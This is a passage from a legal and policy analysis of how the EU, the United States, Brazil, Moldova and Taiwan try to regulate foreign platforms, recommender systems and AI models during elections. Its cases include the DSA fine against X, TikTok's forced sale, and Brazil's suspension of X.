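According to PPC Land, the US government has made the opposite criticism, that the EU uses the DSA to censor speech, alongside threats of tariffs. The fines so far give this claim little support, because none required a platform to remove a political opinion. X was fined over a badge, an advertising database and researchers' access to data, and the other two fines concerned illegal products.

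The Commission also denies singling out American companies. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, points out that the designated companies include Chinese and European companies as well as American ones. The two largest fines went to Chinese-owned marketplaces.

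The censorship criticism is stronger against the recommender cases, in which the Commission may decide how often a platform can recommend lawful videos. In an election case, it would also judge the reach of parties such as the AfD and AUR, which campaign against many of its policies. Even a justified order to reduce one party's reach would look partisan. The Commission could lower the risk of appearing partisan by requiring changes that apply to every party, such as giving less weight to comments from accounts with little history, and by publishing the evidence for them. The company could still ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but the case would probably also outlast the campaign.

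## Where a regulator's legal reach ends

A state's authority over a foreign company consists of jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make rules for conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce, which is the narrower authority to compel obedience. Germany may make rules for a Californian company whose feed German voters use, but German police cannot search the company's offices there without American consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

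### Three grounds for regulating a foreign company

Regulators most often claim authority over a foreign company on the ground that it offers its service locally. The Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on this ground, so X would have duties under it even without an office in the EU.

The second ground is that conduct abroad has effects at home. EU competition law, for instance, covers agreements made elsewhere if they foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. This ground is harder to apply to elections. A post can have some effect in almost any country, so dozens of governments could claim authority over it. A regulator would also struggle to show that the effect was substantial, since small shifts in votes are hard to detect.

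The third ground is a local subsidiary, which a state can regulate like any other domestic company. Like the first two grounds, a subsidiary justifies making a rule, but it also makes the rule easier to enforce because it has staff, a bank account and contracts with advertisers. The largest platforms have subsidiaries in Ireland, but a small country outside the EU, such as Moldova, may have none to act against.

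### A change made in California

Suppose an engineer in California triples the ranking scores of one party's politicians for users in Germany four weeks before a German election. Or suppose the engineer instructs the platform's chatbot, in its system prompt, to present that party favourably. The table shows what different authorities could do.

| Authority | Disclosure | Reversal | If the company refuses |
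|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand code, records and an explanation | Can order it if there is a breach of the DSA | Fines and daily penalties |
| German regulator | Can ask the Commission or the Irish regulator to act | The same | Depends on the Commission or Ireland |
| German court | Can give researchers access to public data | Can ban specific illegal statements or enforce specific duties | Penalties, with help from Irish courts |
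| Moldovan regulator, if the change affected Moldova | Can demand it under Moldovan law | The same | Few options besides blocking the service |
| US authorities | Congress and prosecutors can subpoena records | The First Amendment would probably prevent it | Punishment for contempt |

Disclosure is easier for the Commission to obtain than reversal, because it can request documents before it has proved anything. Reversal requires a breach, which, without a neutrality rule, would have to be a failure to assess or reduce a risk to the election. The Commission would have only days to gather initial evidence of that failure.

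National courts can order changes when the law is more specific. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over the duty to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Meta had to introduce a new interface for Facebook and Instagram there. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews, and treated the summaries as Google's own content. A politician could try the same argument if a chatbot falsely accused them of a crime, but it would not help a party whose programme the chatbot merely describes in unflattering terms.

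If the company ignores an order, the location of its money matters. The EU treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through national courts, so Irish officials could seize assets in Dublin. American courts traditionally do not collect fines for foreign governments, and they may also refuse to enforce other foreign orders. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then ruled the order unenforceable in the United States.

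### Who provides X?

The Commission's €120 million fine against X has become the main test of how far up a company's ownership chain the DSA reaches. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) imposes the fine jointly on the Dublin company that runs X in the EU, two American holding companies above it, and Elon Musk personally, so the Commission can collect the whole sum from any of them.

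X argued that only the Dublin company provides the service in the EU, and that the Commission had addressed its designation of X as a very large platform to that company alone. The DSA does not define "provider", so the Commission interpreted the word according to its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It concluded that a provider is the economic unit that offers the service, and that this unit may consist of several companies and a controlling shareholder. The Commission's main practical argument is that a subsidiary carrying out its parent's instructions cannot redesign the service by itself, so the duties have to bind whoever makes the decisions.

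To establish who exercised decisive influence over X, the Commission borrowed a presumption from EU competition law that a parent owning all of a subsidiary has such influence unless the company can show otherwise. For Musk, the Commission relied on his control of the holding companies and on his posts announcing changes to the blue checkmark and commenting on the end of free data access.

This reading would matter a great deal if an owner steered the platform. X told the Commission in 2025 that the Dublin company would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over the service in the EU. If the law accepted that description, an owner could order a ranking change from California, and the only company with legal duties could truthfully say that it had not ordered the change.

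X has a reasonable counterargument based on the text of the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted the same year, imposes duties on "undertakings", a term that competition law already applies to whole corporate groups. X argued that lawmakers deliberately chose a different word, "provider", for the DSA. The Commission replied that "undertaking" belongs to competition law, and that other EU laws on services use "provider" sometimes for one company and sometimes for an economic unit.

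### Which turnover counts

The DSA caps fines at 6% of the provider's turnover, so the maximum fine also depends on how the provider is defined. The European Commission holds that the relevant turnover is that of the whole economic unit that Musk ultimately controls. It asked for this figure, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings, one of the two holding companies.

The missing figure did not affect this fine. The Commission says that the full €120 million is below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, which implies a turnover of at least

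120 / 0.06 = €2 billion

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) likewise reports that the Commission did not base the fine on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. The court could therefore leave open the question of group turnover.

In a more serious case, the difference could be very large, for example if X Holdings had a turnover of €2 billion and the whole group had €20 billion.

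| Turnover used | Maximum fine | Maximum penalty per day |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €120 million | About €274,000 |
| €20 billion | €1.2 billion | About €2.7 million |

At the lower turnover, daily penalties over a four-week campaign would total about €7.7 million. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump in the 2024 election, so an owner willing to spend on that scale could afford to leave a ranking change in place until election day. The Commission could still impose the larger fine, but only after the vote.

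### X and Musk v Commission

X's Dublin company and X Holdings have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (case T-114/26), and Musk has brought his own case (T-121/26). The second holding company has filed a third, arguing that the Commission never properly notified it of the designation, that "provider" does not cover shareholders, and that separate companies can be treated as one only if the corporate form has been misused (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026).

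The company that acquired X in March 2025 also objects that its share of the fine covers a period before it existed, since the Commission dates the breaches from August 2023. This is one of its better arguments, because under EU competition law a parent company is normally responsible only for the time when it controlled the subsidiary. The court could accept this argument and still uphold the Commission's definition of a provider.

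On 24 September 2026, the US government asked to intervene on the side of X and Musk in the first two cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) makes two main arguments. The first is about territory. A senior official, Brett Shumate, accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The second is about the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts and offences. The department says the Commission extended its scrutiny to Musk as a private individual and to his companies that are unrelated to X.

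The argument about territory is weak if it concerns the service itself, which has many European users and a company in Dublin. It is stronger for the holding companies, whose main link to the EU is their control of that Dublin company. The corporate-veil argument is stronger still, since holding a shareholder personally liable for a company's fine is unusual. But the Commission did not fine the unrelated companies SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, which it had initially included in what it called the "Musk Group". The final decision involves them only in relation to the maximum fine.

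According to Cook and Chan, the Commission answered publicly that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens. Its spokesman did not expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington. The decision gives the fuller legal answer that the DSA regulates an activity on the EU market, regardless of how the company behind it is organised.

The United States must show an interest in the result before the court will let it intervene, and an intervener can only support one side's request. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on the American application or on the fine. Such cases often take years, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice.

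If Musk alone won, the Commission would still have considerable power. It could regulate X through the Dublin company and collect fines from that company's assets. But obtaining records of the owner's instructions would be harder, and the Commission might have to base fines on a much smaller turnover.

### Pressure from the home country

A platform's home country can also make enforcement harder for the regulator. *X v. The European Commission*, published by ADF, an American legal advocacy group that backs X, argues that the DSA was built for "global speech control". But the orders in the X decision concern only the service in the EU, and X's filter for Brazilian elections shows that a platform can apply rules to a single country. The concern still has some basis, because a company might adopt a European rule worldwide if one version is cheaper to run.

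The US First Amendment protects much of what a foreign regulator might want to change about a platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that the government may not interfere with those choices to achieve what it considers a better political balance. The First Amendment does not bind the EU, so X cannot use it as a defence in Dublin, but an American court would probably refuse to enforce a European order to rebalance a feed. The Supreme Court left open whether the protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, so an ordinary engagement ranking may have less protection than an owner's deliberate political tilt.

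The US government has also acted against individuals, barring five Europeans from entering the country in December 2025 over what it called censorship of Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA's introduction, and the heads of organisations that study or combat online hate and disinformation. Such bans cannot stop the Commission from deciding a case, but they could discourage researchers who need to visit the United States, and the Commission relies partly on outside research for evidence.

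In August 2025, President Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and DHL among possible targets. An EU member state that exports many cars might therefore oppose a fine against a platform to protect its exports, regardless of the evidence.

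American officials can also pressure the companies. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that they might break US consumer law if they censored Americans to satisfy foreign rules. Lawmakers have also proposed the No Censors on our Shores Act, which would keep foreign officials who censor Americans out of the United States, and Wyoming's GRANITE Act, which would let people sue foreign governments over censorship orders. Federal law determines when anyone can sue a foreign state, so Wyoming's bill could achieve little unless Congress changes that law.

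Companies have less powerful means of their own. EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* reports that X closed the Commission's advertising account after the fine. Fabbri notes that the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's full decision on X. The committee meant to criticise the Commission, but the publication also gave researchers a rare view of how the Commission builds a case.

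### Evidence in another country

The engineers and internal records that could prove owner steering are usually in the platform's home country. The Commission can send questions to the Dublin company and fine it for misleading answers, but it cannot compel an engineer in California to testify. A company may also fail to supply the information requested, as X did with its group's turnover. The Commission could issue its fine without that number, but if a company refused to hand over internal messages, the Commission would not be able to establish whether the owner had steered the platform.

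Researchers face the same problem as regulators but have fewer powers. By May 2024, X had rejected about 95% of the applications for public data that it had ruled on. It rejected some applicants solely because they worked outside the EU, even though they planned to study risks inside it. The European Commission warned that delays can make research on an election meaningless.

On 22 January 2025, a month before the German election, Democracy Reporting International applied again to X for public data such as the reach, likes and shares of posts. It asked for an answer within five days, according to the English text of the ruling by Berlin Regional Court II. X did not answer in time, so the group sued on 4 February together with GFF, a German civil-rights organisation. Less than 72 hours later, the court ordered X to provide the data until shortly after the election, according to Euronews.

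X contested the order, and the first issue was whether a German court could hear the case. Under EU rules, a claimant normally has to sue a company where it is based, which for X means Ireland. The researchers relied on an exception that allows a case in the place where a harmful event occurs. After a hearing in May 2025, the court accepted that it had jurisdiction and that researchers could claim the data themselves. But it lifted the order because the case had not been urgent enough for an injunction. Heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that X did not have to hand over any data. The ruling was useful for later cases, but it came almost three months after the election.

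Democracy Reporting International asked X for data on Hungary's April 2026 election, and X refused on 12 December 2025. Eleven days later, the Berlin court that had accepted jurisdiction in May decided that it lacked jurisdiction and rejected the group's request. The group appealed to the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) and won on 17 February. This time the order came about eight weeks before the vote, and X had to provide access without its usual quotas until 30 June, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026).

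A German court ordered the Irish subsidiary of X, an American company, to provide data about a Hungarian election. This worked because the subsidiary is in the EU, where member states recognise one another's judgments. The order covered only public data, which would not show whether anyone had changed how X ranked posts.

Even when a regulator obtains a company's documents, the public may not see them. When asked for X's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused to release any part of it, citing a general presumption of confidentiality. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration.

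### Models that nobody operates

The options so far all depend on a company that controls the service, but with an open-weight model there may be no such company. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model, an anonymous user retrains it to favour one party, and a campaign runs it on a rented server as a "neutral voting adviser" on Telegram.

Italy's case against DeepSeek shows how little an order against a model's developer achieves. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the model's weights stayed online, so people in Italy could still download the model or use it through other companies.

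The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model that presents a serious risk, but nobody can recall copies from private computers, and the developer has no list of who has them. A ban on publishing downloadable models might slow their spread, but it would also deprive researchers of models they can inspect for political bias.

Regulators are more likely to succeed with the intermediaries that connect a model to voters. A cloud company can shut down a server, a website that hosts models can delete a modified version, and a platform can remove the accounts through which the model's answers reach people. In the example, removing the accounts would be a matter for Telegram and its Belgian regulator. A regulator could treat the voting adviser like any other deceptive account without finding out which model produced its answers. This would not help against a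 campaign that runs a model on its own machines and posts the text by hand, as some Chinese operators probably do.

### The rule against intervention

The target country can also invoke the international rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to use coercion in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice listed the choice of a political system among these matters. A feed that secretly favors one side would be hard to classify as coercion, because voters remain free to choose. Germany's government has accepted that online disinformation could break the rule, but its example is a campaign that incites riots and seriously disrupts the vote.

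International law imposes the rule against intervention only on states. A state is generally responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. If Beijing secretly told ByteDance to favour a party in Taiwan or Germany, China would be responsible. If a ByteDance manager did the same without any government involvement, no state would have intervened, however large the effect. The location of ByteDance's headquarters in China would not be enough to make China responsible.

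A state is responsible for its officials' conduct only when they act in an official capacity, and Musk's role in the German campaign shows how narrow that test is. He began working for the US government in January 2025, while he was promoting the AfD on X, but he appeared to be posting for himself.

If a state is responsible, the target country can demand that it stop and can take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Both require evidence of the state's involvement, which investigators often cannot get. Against companies acting on their own, the target country has to rely on its domestic law and on whatever assets or staff it can reach.

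The rule against intervention also gives regulators little protection from pressure by a platform's home country. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not regard an American trade embargo as a breach of the rule, so a threat of tariffs over the DSA would probably not be one either. The EU's 2023 law against economic coercion allows it to respond with tariffs or restrictions on foreign services. But using the law in a dispute over a platform fine would require support from a large majority of member states, including some that depend heavily on exports to the United States.

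## Ownership rules, court orders and blocking outside the EU

Governments outside the EU have mostly used blunter tools than the Digital Services Act. The United States forced a sale of TikTok's American business, Brazil blocked X for more than five weeks, Moldova acted against people and parties it accused of working for Russia, and Taiwan restricted some Chinese apps and models.

### The American law on TikTok's owner

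In April 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance gave up control. For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

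The government justified the law by arguing that China could obtain data on 170 million American users and could alter what they saw without anyone noticing. The second reason concerns political influence directly, but the Supreme Court relied on data collection alone when it unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

The court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found that the law did not target any particular message and that keeping data from China was unrelated to the content of speech. The law therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that the concern about its algorithm was a concern about content, which would trigger a stricter test. The court said it did not need to rule on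 the algorithm because Congress would have passed the law to protect data anyway.

The decision therefore does not establish that the US government may force a sale to prevent a slanted feed. A lower court had accepted that justification, but Justice Neil Gorsuch was sceptical, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

TikTok went dark for several hours in January 2025. On his first day in office, President Trump signed an order to keep it running, according to The Times of Israel's *TikTok finalizes deal to create US entity and retrain algorithm, avoiding ban*. The attorney general then wrote to Apple, Google, Oracle and others to justify not enforcing the sale-or-ban law. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) calls the reasoning a radical theory of presidential power that would let a president nullify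 Congress's decisions on foreign affairs. The sale closed in January 2026, 21 months after the law passed.

### Who controls the American algorithm

A new joint venture runs TikTok in the United States. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together hold 45% of it, according to the Justice Department opinion *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled.

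ByteDance also still owns the algorithm's underlying intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an outright sale would have needed Beijing's approval because China has restricted exports of such algorithms since 2020. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee could reach half of the venture's American profits.

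In an announcement published by Silver Lake, the venture says it will retrain, test and update its copy of the model on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Retraining should replace much of what the model learned from earlier users. It might not remove a rule written into the surrounding code, such as a multiplier for certain accounts, so the venture also plans to review the code.

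That review may not find much. In a letter to the venture's president, Senator Markey (2026) cites a Justice Department official's 2024 statement that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle thought reviewing them would take three years. The same official said that a review could not establish whether a feature served commercial or malicious ends. Markey adds that if ByteDance hid a change in an urgent security update, the venture would have to choose between installing the update unchecked and leaving users exposed while reviewers worked.

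Markey asks in his letter whether ByteDance handed over the code once or has a continuing role, which is probably the most important unanswered question about the deal. If ByteDance supplied a single copy, its influence should fade as the venture's engineers change the system, but continuing updates would give it regular opportunities to alter the feed. Markey thinks the licence is the kind of relationship Congress meant to prohibit.

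The Justice Department took a more favourable view, concluding that ByteDance no longer develops or provides the American app, so an earlier ban on installing TikTok on federal devices no longer applies. The White House budget director withdrew the guidance on that ban in August (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). But the department's legal opinion took its account of the algorithm's retraining from a letter by the venture's own lawyer, not from an independent inspection.

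The data protection that justified the law in court is also in some doubt. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compared TikTok's privacy policies from 2024 and 2026. The 2024 policy let companies in the corporate group access user data remotely only "as needed". The 2026 policy dropped that explicit promise, though the change does not show that anyone's access has increased.

### Did political content change?

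Within days of the handover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of Trump and of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Many pointed to ties between Trump and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder. Eight academics tracked public videos before and after the sale for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). Their data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026).

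Posts about ICE, Trump and Jeffrey Epstein fell almost to zero on 25 January, three days after the handover, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. The drop coincided with a server outage, and posts about the main political topics recovered within about a day. Someone deliberately filtering political posts would have no reason to hide recipes, so the outage is a much better explanation. But the researchers could not see individual feeds, and because they counted keywords, a boost for pro-Trump videos could have hidden a cut to anti-Trump ones.

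A later test did separate the two sides. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects (Trump, immigration enforcement, and Israel and the Palestinians). They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from these accounts every hour in April and compared views per follower.

When the researchers treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, the gap between the sides looked overwhelming, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But readings of the same video an hour apart are nearly identical, so they add little independent evidence. To demonstrate the problem, they randomly reassigned accounts to sides, which removes any real difference. The hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time. When they used one figure per account instead, the gap disappeared.

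They measured its size with Cliff's δ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither side tends to rank higher. Ignoring ties, the chance that a random pro-Trump account has more reach than a random anti-Trump account is

(1 + δ) / 2

The estimate for Trump was 0.08, which gives 54%, close to a coin toss. The 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 0.49, or from 33% to about 75%, so the test rules out a very large advantage for either side but not a moderate one.

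The view counts were also worldwide totals, but the venture controls only the American feed, so foreign views would dilute any change. Because the test began after the handover, it cannot show whether the sale changed anything. A better design would run matching test accounts in the United States and in Canada, where ByteDance still controls the feed, and look for changes that appear in only one country.

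There is no good evidence that the new owners have tilted the feed, but the evidence that they have not is weak. The law does little to stop them from tilting it. It transferred control of the feed, which many Americans feared ByteDance would abuse, to owners whom the First Amendment probably protects if they favour a party.

### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil's Supreme Court had more immediate leverage over X because it could cut off the service and reach the owner's money. In 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts under investigation for spreading false claims and attacking Brazil's democratic institutions. Many of the accounts were run by supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. X refused, calling the orders censorship. When Moraes threatened to have its local representative arrested, X closed its Brazilian office in August.

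Brazilian law requires such companies to have a representative in the country. On 30 August, after X missed a deadline to name one, Moraes ordered internet providers to block it. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. A five-judge panel upheld the suspension three days later.

Moraes had already frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, because he considered it and X part of one economic group. In September he had 18.35 million reais transferred from the two companies to cover X's fines, most of it from Starlink. This went further than the European Commission's approach to Musk's companies, since Starlink had no part in running X.

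About three weeks into the suspension, X began to comply. It blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid its remaining fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. Its fines over the whole dispute totalled roughly $5 million, a small sum compared with the loss of about 20 million users. X had met Brazil's demands, which did not include any change in how it ranked posts.

The suspension of X restricted a lot of lawful speech. It affected every user, including candidates and journalists who had broken no law, and was still in place when Brazilians voted in the first round of local elections on 6 October. Many of the original orders were sealed, so the public could not check whether each blocked account had done anything illegal.

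### Brazil's rules on AI in elections

Brazil's electoral court, a separate body that writes election rules and judges cases under them, has gone further in regulating ranking and model behaviour. In February 2024, it required campaigns to label AI-generated material and banned deepfakes intended to help or harm a candidate. A candidate who uses such a deepfake can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat. Platforms can be liable if they do not promptly remove certain kinds of illegal election content. Google responded by ending political ad sales in Brazil.

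In March 2026, the court added two rules for that October's general election. One banned new AI-altered material showing candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A fake recording like the one that spread in Slovakia two days before its 2023 election would fall within that period. The other rule barred AI services from recommending candidates, even when users ask them to. The Dutch data protection authority could only ask chatbot providers not to make such recommendations.

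The second rule is unusually easy to test because an official can ask a chatbot whom to vote for. It is less useful against a chatbot that describes one candidate more warmly without recommending a vote. It would also be hard to enforce against an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

The election filter in X's published code is the clearest sign that Brazilian rules affected a foreign platform's ranking in 2026. None of the measures in the other three countries has produced such a visible change. The code does not show how many posts the filter hid, whether it affected the parties equally or whether it changed any votes.

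The United States responded to Brazil's court orders with tariffs and sanctions. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Bolsonaro's prosecution for an attempted coup and what he called secret censorship orders to American platforms. The United States also revoked Moraes's visa and imposed financial sanctions on him. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway in September. By the end of the year, the United States had exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff and lifted the sanctions on Moraes.

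Brazil's judges did not yield, but Trump's tariff hurt exporters that had nothing to do with X. Because Trump also tied the tariff to Bolsonaro's trial, nobody can say how large it would have been over the platform dispute alone.

### Moldova's dependence on others

Brazil's methods would have been less effective in Moldova. The Moldovan market is too small for a threat of blocking to put much pressure on TikTok or Telegram, and Moldova could not rely on the DSA because it is outside the EU. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, the government could ask platforms to remove the paid network's accounts, but each company decided whether to do so.

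The authorities had much more power over people in Moldova. Six days before the vote, police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for violent unrest. In the final two days, the electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties, citing illegal funding among other grounds.

None of this changed a recommender system or a model. Arresting an organiser can stop future posts, but it doesn't remove the ones already in people's feeds.

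Outsiders filled some of the gap. The EU sent a team of specialists in hybrid threats, and the BBC, DFRLab and Moldovan journalists published the most detailed public evidence on the network, which gave platforms specific information to act on. Moldova got this help partly because its government wants to join the EU, and a country that attracts less foreign attention might not get it.

PAS won about 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The result does not show that these defences worked, because nobody knows how the party would have done without them. But unlike Romania, Moldova did not have to annul its election.

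Moldova's reliance on informal requests also carries a risk, because a private request leaves no order that a channel's owner could challenge. On election day, Telegram's Pavel Durov alleged that French intelligence had asked him, through an intermediary, to help Moldova's government remove channels before the 2024 presidential election. He said Telegram deleted a few that broke its rules but refused a second list because nearly all the channels on it were legitimate. Durov was facing criminal charges in France and had a motive to accuse it, but without an order the public cannot easily test either side's account.

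### Taiwan's restrictions on Chinese apps and models

China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, has legal power over the companies behind several apps popular there. Taiwan banned TikTok from government devices years ago and DeepSeek in early 2025. These bans protect official data, but they do not affect the feeds or chatbot answers voters get on their own phones.

Taiwan has not banned TikTok for the public, but in December 2025 it ordered a one-year block of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with about three million Taiwanese users, after the company failed to respond to official demands. The government's legal ground was fraud rather than political content, as police had linked the app to about 1,700 fraud cases. The opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer relations with China, called the block censorship.

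Fraud is easier to document than influence on voters, and the fraud figures gave Taiwan's government a reason to block Xiaohongshu that did not depend on anyone's opinions. But the block also cut off the app's political content, so critics had grounds to suspect a second motive. The block could not make Xiaohongshu change how it ranked content while the company was unwilling to deal with Taiwan's authorities.

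Taiwan's government has also funded TAIDE, a project that adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models to Taiwanese text. This gives public bodies and companies an alternative to Chinese models without forbidding anyone to use DeepSeek. But it protects only the people who use it, and Llama's original training data may also contain Chinese state media.

Taiwan changed its election laws in 2023 to address deepfakes. A candidate can ask the police to analyse a suspicious recording and, if they find that it is fake, require a platform to remove it within two days. Most regulators take longer, but two days is still too slow for a recording that appears on the eve of a vote.

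Such a recording appeared during Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. According to Microsoft, the Chinese network Spamouflage posted fake audio in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, endorsed another candidate. YouTube removed it before it reached many people. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won with 40% of the vote. Monitoring found an attempt that, like most campaigns elsewhere, had a small audience, but it could not show how other Chinese material affected voters.

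### What explains the differences

| | United States | Brazil | Moldova | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | Forced sale | Blocking, frozen accounts, election rules | Police, party exclusions, requests to platforms | Device bans, blocking, takedown rules |
| Change in ranking or model | Retraining promised, details unknown | Filter in X's code; ban on voting advice | None shown | None shown |
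| Speed | 21 months | About three weeks for X to comply | Days for police; up to the company for posts | Two days for a confirmed deepfake |
| Cost in speech | Hours offline, threat of a full ban | X offline for 39 days | Two parties excluded just before the vote | Xiaohongshu blocked for a year |
| Cost in trade | Sale depended partly on Beijing | US tariffs and sanctions | Little | Little |

Market size explains much of the contrast between Brazil and Moldova. X stood to lose millions of Brazilian users, and Starlink had money the court could reach. The United States is an even larger market, but it did not get everything its law required. ByteDance could refuse to sell its algorithm because the Chinese government controlled its export, so the company kept the technology and an income from it.

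Courts helped Brazil act quickly because a judge could order a block, freeze accounts and collect fines without waiting for a regulator to finish an investigation. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law only a week after hearing the case, but the president then chose not to enforce it, which limited the ruling's effect.

Alliances can help or hinder a country's efforts to act against foreign influence on platforms. Moldova got investigators and expertise from the EU, and Taiwan benefited when an American platform removed a Chinese fake. Brazil, by contrast, was in a dispute with a company that had its home government's support. A small country that depended on American trade or military protection might have backed down, even with an equally strong legal case.

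### The same tools against opponents

A government can use all of these powers to silence its critics. When a platform must have a local representative, courts can serve orders on that representative, but the state can also threaten them. In September 2021, Russian officials threatened to prosecute local employees of Apple and Google. Both companies then removed jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's app, which told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party.

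Threatening to block a service can work as well as blocking it. The day before Turkey's 2023 election, Twitter restricted some accounts there, and Musk said the alternative was having the whole service throttled. For the company, this was the same choice it later faced in Brazil, between blocking some accounts and losing its users in the country. Whether the orders were legitimate depends on what the accounts had done and whether an independent court could check this.

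A less obvious weakness of the American ownership law is the discretion it gives the president, who can designate other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary, decide whether a sale is good enough and, as the TikTok case showed, leave the law unenforced for a year in the meantime. A platform subject to these decisions has a strong reason to please the president, even if nobody asks it to change its feed. The academics who studied the handover add that false accusations can make this worse, because a company that expects to be accused of favouritism anyway has less to lose by showing it.

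Brazil's suspension order was public, and other judges reviewed it within days, but the orders against individual accounts were sealed. Moldova's excluded parties had almost no time to appeal before voting began. A state can reduce the risk of abuse by publishing each order with its legal reason, having a different judge review it before the election, and applying the same rule to the governing party's accounts. Private requests to a platform's owner avoid all of these checks, even when a government makes them to protect an election.
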